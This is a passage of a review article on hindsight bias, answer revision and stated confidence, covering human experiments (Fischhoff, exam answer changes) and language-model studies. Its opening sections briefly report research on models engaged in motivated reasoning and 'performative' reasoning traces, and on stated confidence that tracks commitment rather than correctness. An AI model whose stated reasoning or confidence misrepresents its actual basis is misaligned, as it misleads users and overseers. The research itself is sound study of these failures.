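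A model's internal states can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin could usually recover the hinted option from the internal states of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, even when the model had rejected that option. They could also detect motivated reasoning with probes, but did not test whether the features those probes rely on cause it.

A probe may also detect something that leads to the answer rather than the answer itself. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "impossible" or "implausible". If a model's internal state represents an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima as out of place, it contains the relevant fact, but whether the model has then decided on an answer depends partly on how "decided" is defined.

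Being able to read an answer from a model's activations early in its reasoning also does not show that the model would give that answer if it had to stop then. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), when models were interrupted during a calculation, their answers usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends comparing a probe's output with the answer the model prefers at each point, checking whether that preference lasts, and intervening on the activations.

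Interventions on activations also need careful interpretation. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer from one model's activations on a puzzle with invented words. When the removal was strong, the model's sentences stayed intact but the answer words lost their endings ("wumpus" became "wumpu"). So at least part of that direction was involved in writing the word rather than judging whether it was right.

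A model's commitment to an answer also doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes that its measure tracks the answer a model eventually gives, so a model can commit to a wrong answer as firmly as to a right one. Similarly, the probe's 90% in *Reasoning Theater* is the chance that the model will choose an option, not that the option is correct.

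### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

A model's stated confidence may have a similar problem. Kumaran tested this in 2026 with a two-phase task. In the first phase, the model answered a question and, in response to a separate prompt, rated its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale or from 0 to 100. In the second, it was given its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The first-phase prompts did not mention this choice.

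For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

The table covers four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) answering two sets of multiple-choice questions without a reasoning trace.

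| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Range of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Verbal scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |

Stated confidence usually predicted what the model would do much better than it predicted whether the model's answer was right. In some cases, it was barely better than chance at identifying right answers. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. The median for the 0 to 100 ratings excludes Gemma 4 on one set of questions, where over 98% of its ratings were 100.

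A gap between how well a model's confidence predicts its decisions and how well it predicts correctness proves little by itself. Suppose a model's confidence is its best estimate of the chance that it is right, and it withholds every answer below 60%. Its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.7.

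Kumaran therefore removed the part of the verbal ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse calculation, the part of token probability that verbal ratings could not account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Stated confidence thus contains something that affects whether the model stands by an answer but has no consistent relation to whether the answer is right. The test can't identify this component, which could be a separate readiness to commit, as Kumaran argues, or a mistaken self-assessment that persists from the rating to the decision.

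Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered and before any mention of withholding answers. The probes predicted the later decision to give or withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the decision depends on the model's own state, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. A probe placed just before the answer predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68, so most of the signal about the decision appeared once the model had answered.

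Kumaran took a direction in Gemma 4 linked to low stated confidence, removed whatever it shared with token probability, and steered the model along what remained. The model withheld more answers. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed its decisions, so both kinds of confidence seem to influence them.

Four reasoning models showed the same gap for stated confidence. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. The contrast with token probability was less clear, with stated confidence better at identifying right answers in four of the seven combinations that had both measures. The answer is usually already fixed by the time a reasoning model writes it, so the probability of the final letter reveals little of the earlier uncertainty.

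### What this means for studies of stated confidence

Kumaran's results change how one should interpret a rise or fall in confidence after review. A model whose confidence goes from 70% to 85% may have found support for its answer, or it may only have become more likely to keep it. The results don't invalidate calibration scores based on stated confidence, because a stated confidence of 90% misleads users if the model is right 60% of the time, whatever the number reflects internally.

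This affects Zong and colleagues' work on models that criticize their own confidence and Harshavardhan's test of elaboration, since both relied on stated percentages. It is especially relevant to Prasad and Nguyen's debating models, which may have become more committed to their assigned side without assessing it as better supported. The two-turn advice experiment is less affected because it used token probabilities.

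Extending this result to self-correction is an inference, because Kumaran measured confidence only once and never asked the models to revise. Token probabilities would not solve the problem, because they shift with the preceding text and are less informative in reasoning models. The safest course is to measure confidence in more than one way and report right and wrong answers separately. Asking the model whether it would stand by its answer would also show how much of the change in confidence reflects commitment to that answer.

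### Explaining an error after learning the truth

Models can also explain their mistakes once someone has told them the right answer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45, and to state their confidence. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets, so style was a misleading clue to age. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

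After most sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model why it had made its choices. The table shows how often these explanations mentioned stereotypes, alongside the models' accuracy and confidence in the sessions that gave no background about the texts. The last column is the correlation between confidence and correctness across all the matching conditions.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes | Correlation |
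|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 | +0.02 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more than any other model, yet it was the least accurate and the most confident. It may have mentioned them more partly because it had more errors to explain than Claude Fable 5, which made few. But GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 also made many errors and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. How readily a model described a bias therefore did not reliably indicate how well it avoided the bias or how cautious it was.

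Three texts on one topic can't show how common this is, and Lee counted a word stem without checking that every use described the model's own reasoning. The later sessions did not test learning, because each began with no record of earlier explanations. Repeating the task within the same conversation would have shown whether a correct diagnosis helps a model make better judgments or state more accurate confidence, but Lee did not do this.

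## Human experiments on hindsight and on changing one's own answers

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on hindsight bias in the 1970s. Other researchers have studied what people do with their own earlier answers, in work on exams, feedback and choices. This is closer to what a model does when it reviews its work.

### The Gurkha experiment

Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One described the start of Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their way of fighting. The British commanders were used to war on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers became cautious only after sharp defeats.

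One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a sentence added, which gave each group a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Three of these groups therefore read a false outcome. All the students then judged, in light of the passage, how likely each of the four outcomes had been, and rated how relevant each fact was to the result.

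Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two clinical cases, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had read only the passage. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Each student's four probabilities had to add up to 100%, so the average without outcome knowledge was 25%, and learning of an outcome raised it to about 36%. "Creeping determinism" is a strong name for a shift of this size, and only about 2% of the students who knew an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

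The outcome students read also changed which facts they thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave great weight to the British officers' hard-won caution, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought it rather irrelevant.

These results don't prove that the students made a mistake, because nobody knows the true probability of a British victory in 1814, and news of the result might have taught them something about such wars. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their average answers could be checked against those of the group that had read only the passage. They still rated the outcome they knew too high, by about 9.2 points on average, and erred in this direction in 13 of 16 cases.

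In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome had to guess the answers of other students who did not. Their guesses of the outcome's probability were 8.7 points higher than those of students who made the same guess without knowing the outcome. Telling students to set the outcome aside thus removed very little of its effect. Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice how knowing the outcome affects their judgment or cannot undo the effect.

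### Remembering old forecasts

Those experiments compared different groups of people, but Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also followed the same people over time. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, their subjects estimated the chances of various events, such as Nixon visiting Lenin's tomb. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the subjects tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. According to Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016) in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, people who had thought Nixon unlikely to meet Chairman Mao later recalled that they had thought it likely.

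This distortion affected how well calibrated the forecasts appeared. Events that subjects had originally almost ruled out happened too often for the forecasts to be well calibrated, but almost none of the events they remembered almost ruling out happened. Anyone who checked their calibration from memory would have missed the surprises that showed where they had been overconfident.

### Two designs and three kinds of bias

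The Nixon study uses the memory design, in which people make a judgment, learn the truth and then try to recall what they said. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, someone guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and later remembers having guessed 80. Control questions, for which the person never learns the answer, show how much of the error is ordinary forgetting.

In the hypothetical design, people learn the truth first and then say what they would have answered without it. Researchers compare their answers with those of people who did not know the truth, as Fischhoff did with the Gurkha war. Participants don't have to remember an earlier answer, but the design measures bias only as a difference between groups, so it cannot show that any one person was biased. Researchers have recently begun to run both designs on language models.

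Psychologists also distinguish three errors people may make in hindsight. They may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), see the outcome as inevitable ("it had to happen"), or believe they foresaw it ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs arrange these as levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, and expect a change at a higher level to affect those below it.

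Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, treat the three as independent because experiments have found that they can occur separately. For example, an outcome seems more inevitable when people have an explanation for it, and less foreseeable when it surprises them. In one study they describe, people who lost imaginary money on a risky share purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before. A study that measures only one of the three can therefore miss the others.

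### How large the effect is

Researchers usually report the size of hindsight bias as d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, this means about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it above the average of those who don't.

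An earlier meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found an effect of similar size but called it small. It pooled 122 studies and reported an overall correlation of 0.17, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.35 for groups of equal size. It also found that factual "almanac" questions, such as the one about piano keys, can produce unusually large effects.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed direct replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on ignoring a known outcome with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60, larger than in either meta-analysis. They also used 608 people to repeat a related experiment on how knowing the result of a scientific study affects how likely people think it is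 to recur. The average d there was 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

One of the failed replications is a Brazilian study of 431 people by Seda and colleagues (2025), *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*. They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.37. The interval extends much further above 0.12 than below it, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

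The other failure to reproduce the bias, Pinto (2024), may not be separate evidence, because the two studies may describe the same sample. Both extended Fischhoff's experiment to symptoms of depression, and they report their main result in almost the same words. Even so, the Brazilian result is a reason not to assume that short historical passages will produce the bias everywhere. Many more studies, using other materials and methods, support hindsight bias in general.

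### Altered memory and updated knowledge

Most explanations of the memory effect begin with forgetting. Someone who remembers their first guess can repeat it, but someone who has forgotten it has to work it out again, now knowing the right answer.

One model of this reconstruction, SARA ("selective activation and reconstructive anchoring"), treats memory as a network of associated facts. Learning the right answer strengthens the links to facts that fit it, and the answer then acts as a cue when the person tries to recall what she used to think. Both effects bring up facts that support the right answer. Someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower was 100 metres high, and then learned that it is 324, might "remember" guessing 200.

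Another model, RAFT ("reconstruction after feedback with take the best"), concerns choices between two options, such as whether Hamburg or Heidelberg is the larger city. According to RAFT, people decide by using clues, starting with the one they trust most. For example, someone who doesn't know whether Heidelberg has a major port becomes more inclined to assume that it has none after learning that Hamburg is larger. When she later tries to recall her choice, she repeats her reasoning with the updated clues and arrives at Hamburg, even if she originally chose Heidelberg.

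Both models describe largely automatic processes, but some experiments suggest that the bias is less automatic. Bernstein and colleagues report that it disappears when experimenters discredit the supposedly correct answer. If learning the answer had permanently rewritten the memory, a later retraction should not have removed the bias. In one study, the bias also disappeared when people had to keep an eight-digit number in mind, but not when the number had two digits. Participants had to remember the number both while learning the answer and while recalling their own, so it is unclear which step takes effort.

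### Explanations and motives

Causal model theory gives deliberate thought a larger role. When an outcome surprises people, they look for causes, picking out the earlier facts that could have led to it and neglecting those that pointed elsewhere. If they find a satisfying explanation, the outcome comes to seem inevitable. Otherwise it stays surprising, and they may even underestimate how likely they had thought it was.

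Bernstein and colleagues describe work in which Yopchick and Kim used a fictional battle to test the role of explanation in hindsight bias. When readers learned that the winning side had better troop discipline, they overestimated how likely a naive reader would think that side was to win. They showed no bias when the only extra fact was that the winners had started the battle by marching west. When the side with better discipline lost, the bias reversed. Readers therefore showed hindsight bias only when they knew both the outcome and a fact that seemed to explain it.

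Surprise had a similar effect in a study of animated traffic scenes. People who already knew that a crash was coming judged when someone else would see that it was unavoidable. Their judgments showed no bias for unsurprising crashes, but were too early for moderately surprising ones and too late for very surprising ones.

People can also have motives for revising how likely something seemed. After the Israeli election of 1999, supporters of the losing candidate, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. This may have eased their disappointment, since a defeat that was bound to happen is less regrettable. Laid-off factory workers, by contrast, rated the layoffs as less foreseeable than colleagues who kept their jobs did. If nobody could have seen the layoffs coming, the workers could not blame themselves for failing to prepare.

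Roese and Vohs reconcile these findings by considering how much control people had over the outcome. They suggest that bystanders to a bad outcome like to think they saw it coming, while people who might have prevented it prefer to think that nobody could have foreseen it. The explanation is plausible, but it can account for a change in either direction. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from their meta-analysis that cognitive causes probably matter more than motives.

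### Whether the shift is rational learning

If RAFT is right, hindsight bias is a side effect of keeping one's knowledge up to date, and it may not be an error at all. Fischhoff himself gave the best argument that it isn't. Suppose a judge knows of four earlier wars just like the one with the Gurkhas, two of which the Gurkhas won. Before hearing the result of this fifth war, the judge should put their chance of winning at 50%. If they win, they have won three out of five, and a higher figure is reasonable for the next such war.

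In newer experiments, learning and bias occurred together. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, set out to replicate a 2023 study in which people judged several objects and then learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. Participants' memory of their own judgments shifted towards the truth, even for objects whose values they had not learned. Their estimates for new objects also improved, apparently because of the same learning.

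After learning the outcome, the judge may give the Gurkhas 60% in the next war, but should still report having given them 50% in the last one. Fischhoff's second and third experiments asked for the judgment someone would make without knowing the outcome, and people got it wrong. A judge who mistakes the new figure for the old one will also find the result less surprising than it was, and will see less reason to question the method that produced the first estimate.

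This reply assumes that people try to leave out what they know. Some researchers argue that people use that knowledge on purpose, because they think ignoring it would be foolish. If so, part of the measured bias is disagreement with the instructions, and clearer instructions should reduce it.

### Asking again without the outcome

Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested whether people who know an outcome can still give an uninformed judgment. They gave 90 people short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. Each person judged one scenario before learning the outcome and again afterwards. For another scenario, they did this in reverse order. They first saw the outcome and were told to answer as if they did not know it. They then saw the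 scenario again without the outcome and were asked to try not to use it. The table shows the average probability people gave to the actual outcome.

| Order | First judgment | Second judgment, minutes later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shown second | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| Outcome shown first, then removed | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

The top row shows ordinary hindsight bias. In the bottom row, the average fell by almost ten points when the outcome was no longer on the page, and ended very close to the average for people who had never seen it. This should not have happened if learning an outcome permanently changed what people could report. Salmen and colleagues think that people respond to what the questioner seems to want. When an experimenter displays an outcome prominently, people assume it is relevant, even if told to ignore it. When the experimenter asks again without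 it, they take this as a request for a different answer.

The match with the uninformed average is limited evidence that people can recover their earlier view. That average was almost exactly 50%, which is also the obvious figure for anyone pretending not to know which of two outcomes occurred. A scenario in which uninformed people favoured one outcome by 80% to 20% would be a harder test.

Two weeks later, 64 participants judged the same scenarios again, without the outcomes on the page. By then they had learned both outcomes, but their answers differed by nine points depending on which judgment they had given last. Salmen and colleagues compare this to "saying is believing", the finding that people come to believe what they have told others. However, the last judgment was also higher when people had seen the outcome more recently. A gap of a few minutes is unlikely to matter much after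 two weeks, but the experiment cannot fully rule out its effect.

The participants had little insight into how knowing the outcome affected their judgments. After each judgment, they rated whether it resembled one typically made with or without outcome knowledge, and their ratings did not match the actual differences. Two weeks later, people who said they remembered their earlier answers exactly showed more bias than those who only recognized the scenario.

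### What reduces the bias

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, concludes that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might help. Salmen and colleagues had also explained the bias to their participants in advance, and it appeared at its usual strength whenever the outcome was shown on the page.

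Training people to judge their own performance better did not help either, in an experiment on the use of external memory aids. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that when 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task, their memories shifted towards how well they had actually done (d = 0.36). The shift was about the same size in all four groups, whatever training they had received. This is an unusually close human parallel to the question of recalibration, since recalled confidence moved closer to actual performance, but only because people misremembered it.

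The method with the best record against hindsight bias is to consider the opposite, which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which doctors read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some doctors then gave one reason for each possible diagnosis, including the wrong ones. They showed less hindsight bias than doctors who didn't do this, though they still showed some. The exercise counters the habit of settling on the first explanation that fits.

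Considering the opposite can backfire if people have to do too much of it. In several studies, people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more bias than those who had to think of two. Ten ways are hard to find, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. When experimenters encouraged them to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the effect disappeared. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives.

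Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

### Hindsight bias in Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets researchers compare what people wrote about a subject before and after an event. Its rules require reliable sources, which might keep its authors' biases out of the articles. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study that compared old and new versions of articles on many kinds of events. Most articles showed no hindsight bias, but those about disasters did.

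Disasters may be different because people want to know why they happened, and explaining the causes in an article means selecting the facts that led to the outcome. This fits causal model theory, but the difference between kinds of articles does not prove that explaining the causes produced it.

In the same earlier study, reading a biased article about an event caused hindsight bias in people who had not known of the event and increased it in people who had. *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures* describes a similar test with 446 people from six countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States. They read either a version of an article about the Fukushima nuclear plant from before the 2011 disaster or a later version. Those who read the later version rated the disaster as more likely.

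Some of that difference could reflect legitimate learning, because an article written after the disaster can include facts about the plant's weaknesses that the earlier one lacked. Such facts would justify a higher estimate of the risk, but not the belief that people could have known it from what was public at the time.

### Changing answers on a test

Students reviewing their exam answers are a closer parallel to a model correcting itself unaided than people in hindsight experiments, who learn the outcome. Many students believe they should trust their first instinct. *Staying with Initial Answers on Objective Tests* (Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger, 1984) reviewed decades of research on this belief and found that most answer changes went from wrong to right.

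Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, counted the eraser marks on 1,561 multiple-choice exam papers from a psychology course and found 3,291 changed answers.

| Change | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 51% |
| Right to wrong | 25% |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 23% |

Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by two to one, for a net gain of about half a question per student. The students did slightly better than the hypothetical model in the earlier 100-answer example, where 48% of the changes were helpful and 32% were harmful.

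Kruger and colleagues argue that the belief in first instincts survives because giving up a right answer is more frustrating than failing to change a wrong one. Students therefore remember giving up right answers better and come to think that it happens more often. This bias in how they remember their revisions makes them revise too little.

These figures do not show that students would gain by changing more answers. Nobody told them which answers to reconsider, so they presumably changed the ones they had come to doubt. A student who had to look for problems in every answer might do much worse, as GPT-3.5 did on everyday questions. Eraser marks do not record confidence, so the exam counts are evidence only about accuracy.

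When the answer is a number, people who are unsure can average two answers instead of choosing between them. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had people estimate the dates of historical events, then assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the first alone, and the gain was larger than when people simply estimated twice. Criticizing an answer can therefore produce useful information even when the new answer should not replace the old one.

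### Confident errors after feedback

In a 2001 study by Butterfield and Metcalfe, people answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the right answers. On a later test, they were more likely to correct errors they had been confident about than errors they had been unsure about. Psychologists call this hypercorrection.

Surprise is one likely reason, since people pay more attention to feedback that contradicts something they were sure of. Another is that people tend to make confident errors on subjects they know something about, so they may already half know the right answer. Bernstein and colleagues describe this explanation, and Metcalfe and Finn tested it in 2011. When participants had to guess again after an error, their second guesses were more often right if they had been confident in the first. In those cases, the feeling of having known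 the answer all along has some basis.

Hypercorrection does not show that people recalibrate on their own, because they learned from feedback which answers were wrong. They don't have that information when they check their own work. The correction is also not always permanent. *The Hypercorrection Effect Persists over a Week, but High-Confidence Errors Return* (Butler, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) reports that people who at first corrected a confident error were liable to repeat it once they had forgotten the right answer.

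Feedback can also inflate people's confidence in how they reached an answer. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which people watched a video about a couple, learned that one partner had had an affair, and guessed which one. Those who then learned they had guessed correctly were more likely to say they had paid close attention, the video had supported their guess, and the judgment had been easy. They also rated themselves as better at understanding people in general.

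### Preferring what one chose

Choice-supportive bias requires no feedback. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked people to choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features, and later asked them which option each feature belonged to. People tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen and bad features to the one they had rejected.

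Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory Attributions for Choices*, separated the effect of choosing an option from the effect of believing one had chosen it by misleading some people about their earlier choices. Those people's memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen, even though they had rejected it. Similarly, in an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer once the prompt attributed it to another model.

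Older research on this tendency has a flaw that also affects some tests of language models. In a typical experiment, people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's fell, which psychologists took as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if preferences never changed. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with equal ratings are seldom equally attractive, and the choice reveals which one the person liked better. The second rating may simply reflect that existing preference more accurately.

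The same problem arises when people grow more confident in an answer they kept, because holding up under review can be evidence that the answer is right. To show that the choice itself raised their confidence, an experimenter has to vary what people believe they chose while holding everything else fixed, as Henkel and Mather did.

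## Hindsight tests on language models, and how far the human comparison holds

Experimenters can test a language model for hindsight bias by asking it the same question in separate conversations, with and without the outcome. Few researchers have done so. The model learns an outcome in these experiments, so the results bear only indirectly on self-correction. They show whether a model can still report how likely something looked before it had more information.

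### Hindsight in a battery of 30 biases

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias they wrote a control and a treatment version of a decision, which differed in the part meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, with five tests of each bias per scenario, or 1,000 tests per bias. The models reasoned freely and then chose an option on a 7-point or 11-point scale.

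The score for each pair of answers, a₁ and a₂, was

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / the larger of |a₁ − y₁| and |a₂ − y₂|,

where y₁ and y₂ are reference values and k is a constant. Every one of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

This is evidence that knowing an outcome could shift the answers of some models from 2024, but it doesn't show how far. The score is relative, so with reference values of zero, answers of 10% and 20% get the same score as answers of 40% and 80%. A bias in the battery can also run in the opposite direction from the human one. For example, people tend to prefer the status quo, but the models on average preferred change.

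### Estimates with and without a known outcome

Jhang (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. It used 105 everyday situations from a public collection, 15 for trial runs and 90 for the main experiment. Each situation had two possible effects, and both could happen, or neither. In an invented example of the same style, a boy drops a glass on a stone floor, and the two possible effects are that the glass breaks and that his mother comes into the room.

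Jhang asked for the probability of each effect under four conditions, always in a new conversation:

- In foresight, the model knew only the situation.
- In the second condition, the prompt disclosed that the effect had happened, told the model to set this aside, and asked it to reconstruct a prediction "from the situation alone".
- The third asked the same retrospective question without the instruction to set the outcome aside.
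- The fourth disclosed the outcome and then repeated the foresight question.

The main measure, b, is the average shift over the two effects:

b = ½ × [(R₁ − F₁) + (R₂ − F₂)],

where F is the foresight estimate and R the estimate reconstructed under the instruction. Human hindsight bias would make b positive. The table gives average shifts from foresight in percentage points. The third column comes from adding two published differences, and the last gives the average probability, in percent, when the model had just learned that the effect had happened.

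| Model | Told to set the outcome aside (95% interval) | Not told to | Foresight question repeated after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 (−3.6 to −1.0) | +46.0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 (−4.8 to −1.6) | +0.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 (−4.0 to +0.02) | +9.0 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 (−6.0 to −2.1) | −3.1 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 (−12.2 to −3.2) | +46.4 | 94 |
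| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | +49.6 | 93 |

When told to set the outcome aside, five of the six configurations gave estimates slightly below their foresight estimates, the reverse of the human bias. Jhang's discussion gives smaller figures for the first four rows (−1.23, −1.84, −0.29 and −2.42). These are upper bounds on the shift rather than averages, so they are the values nearest zero that are still compatible with the data at the chosen confidence level.

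The preregistered tests were only for a shift in the human direction, and they found none in those four configurations, so the evidence for a reverse shift is descriptive. All four average shifts are also smaller than five points, the threshold Jhang set in advance for the smallest shift of practical interest.

Without the instruction, three models raised their estimates by 46 to 50 points. If the models took the question to be about the earlier prediction, this is hindsight bias several times as large as in people. But a jump of that size suggests they were often just reporting that the effect had happened. GPT-6.1 Sol's foresight estimates can't have averaged more than 54%, because adding 46 points to anything higher would exceed 100%.

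The last column also suggests that the models understood the questions differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-reasoning version of Gemini gave an average probability of only about 75% to effects that the prompt said had happened. Jhang counts this as error, but these two models may have taken "how likely" to mean how likely the effect was in such a situation. That would also explain why leaving out the instruction made so little difference to them.

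### Why the estimates might fall below foresight

Overcorrection is one plausible explanation for the reverse shift, though the experiment does not show that it occurred. A model that allows for the influence of the outcome but subtracts too much will end up below its foresight estimate.

The difference in wording could explain the result equally well. The foresight question asked for a probability, while the retrospective question asked the model to reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone. That instruction might lower estimates by two or three points whether or not the model knew the outcome. Testing this would require a condition that used the retrospective wording without disclosing any outcome, which Jhang did not include.

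Jhang mentions two other possible influences. The first is that the models may have seen the situations in training, since they have been public for years. However, remembering which effect the collection marks as correct should raise the estimate for that effect and lower the estimate for the other, and these changes would tend to offset each other because b averages the two. The second is random variation in the foresight estimates, which is also an unlikely cause. It would distort a comparison of effects chosen for their high or low foresight estimates, but b includes all the effects.

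The direction of the shift also depends on the answer format. Jhang repeated the experiment, asking for five weighted estimates and taking their weighted average. Claude Sonnet 5.5's shift shrank to −1.4 points, and the high-reasoning Gemini's changed from −4.0 to +0.5. The shift for gpt-oss-120b rose from zero to +6.2 (3.6 to 8.8), not far from the 9.2 points Fischhoff found when he gave people a similar instruction. Changing the format can therefore alter the shift by as much as the size of the effect itself, so a small negative average is weak evidence of a stable tendency.

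### Later information in medical cases

At least one study, *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), reports that models' judgments shift in the same direction as people's. It examined how exposure to future data affects models' judgments about clinical timelines. According to Jhang, the shifts it found are consistent with hindsight.

This doesn't contradict the small reverse shifts, because the tasks are different. Later events in a patient's record can also be evidence about an earlier stage of the illness. A shift is an error only if the question is what someone could have concluded at the time.

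Hindsight can also enter a test through the text of the case, before any model makes a judgment. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) looked for this in medical benchmarks built from hospital records. Benchmark builders often write patient descriptions from discharge summaries, whose authors already knew the diagnosis.

Zhu and colleagues tested four models on 1,053 emergency admissions, asking them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right in 25.4% of cases when given a reconstruction of the information the hospital had when the patient arrived, based on the triage record and earlier medical history. They were right in 39.7% of cases with a benchmark-style summary and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

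Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered accuracy with every kind of text but did not narrow the gaps between them. Rewriting the reconstruction as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so prose style explains little. The clues seem to come from which symptoms the text mentions and from revealing medical terms such as "melena", which points to bleeding in the gut.

This resembles Fischhoff's finding that the ending people read changed which facts they thought mattered. A doctor who knows the diagnosis may likewise record the symptoms that fit it. But the patient may also have reported those symptoms on arrival, and the database has no bedside notes from that time. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Either way, a model that reads such a text is not truly in a foresight condition, even if the text never states the outcome.

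### Outcomes a model learned in training

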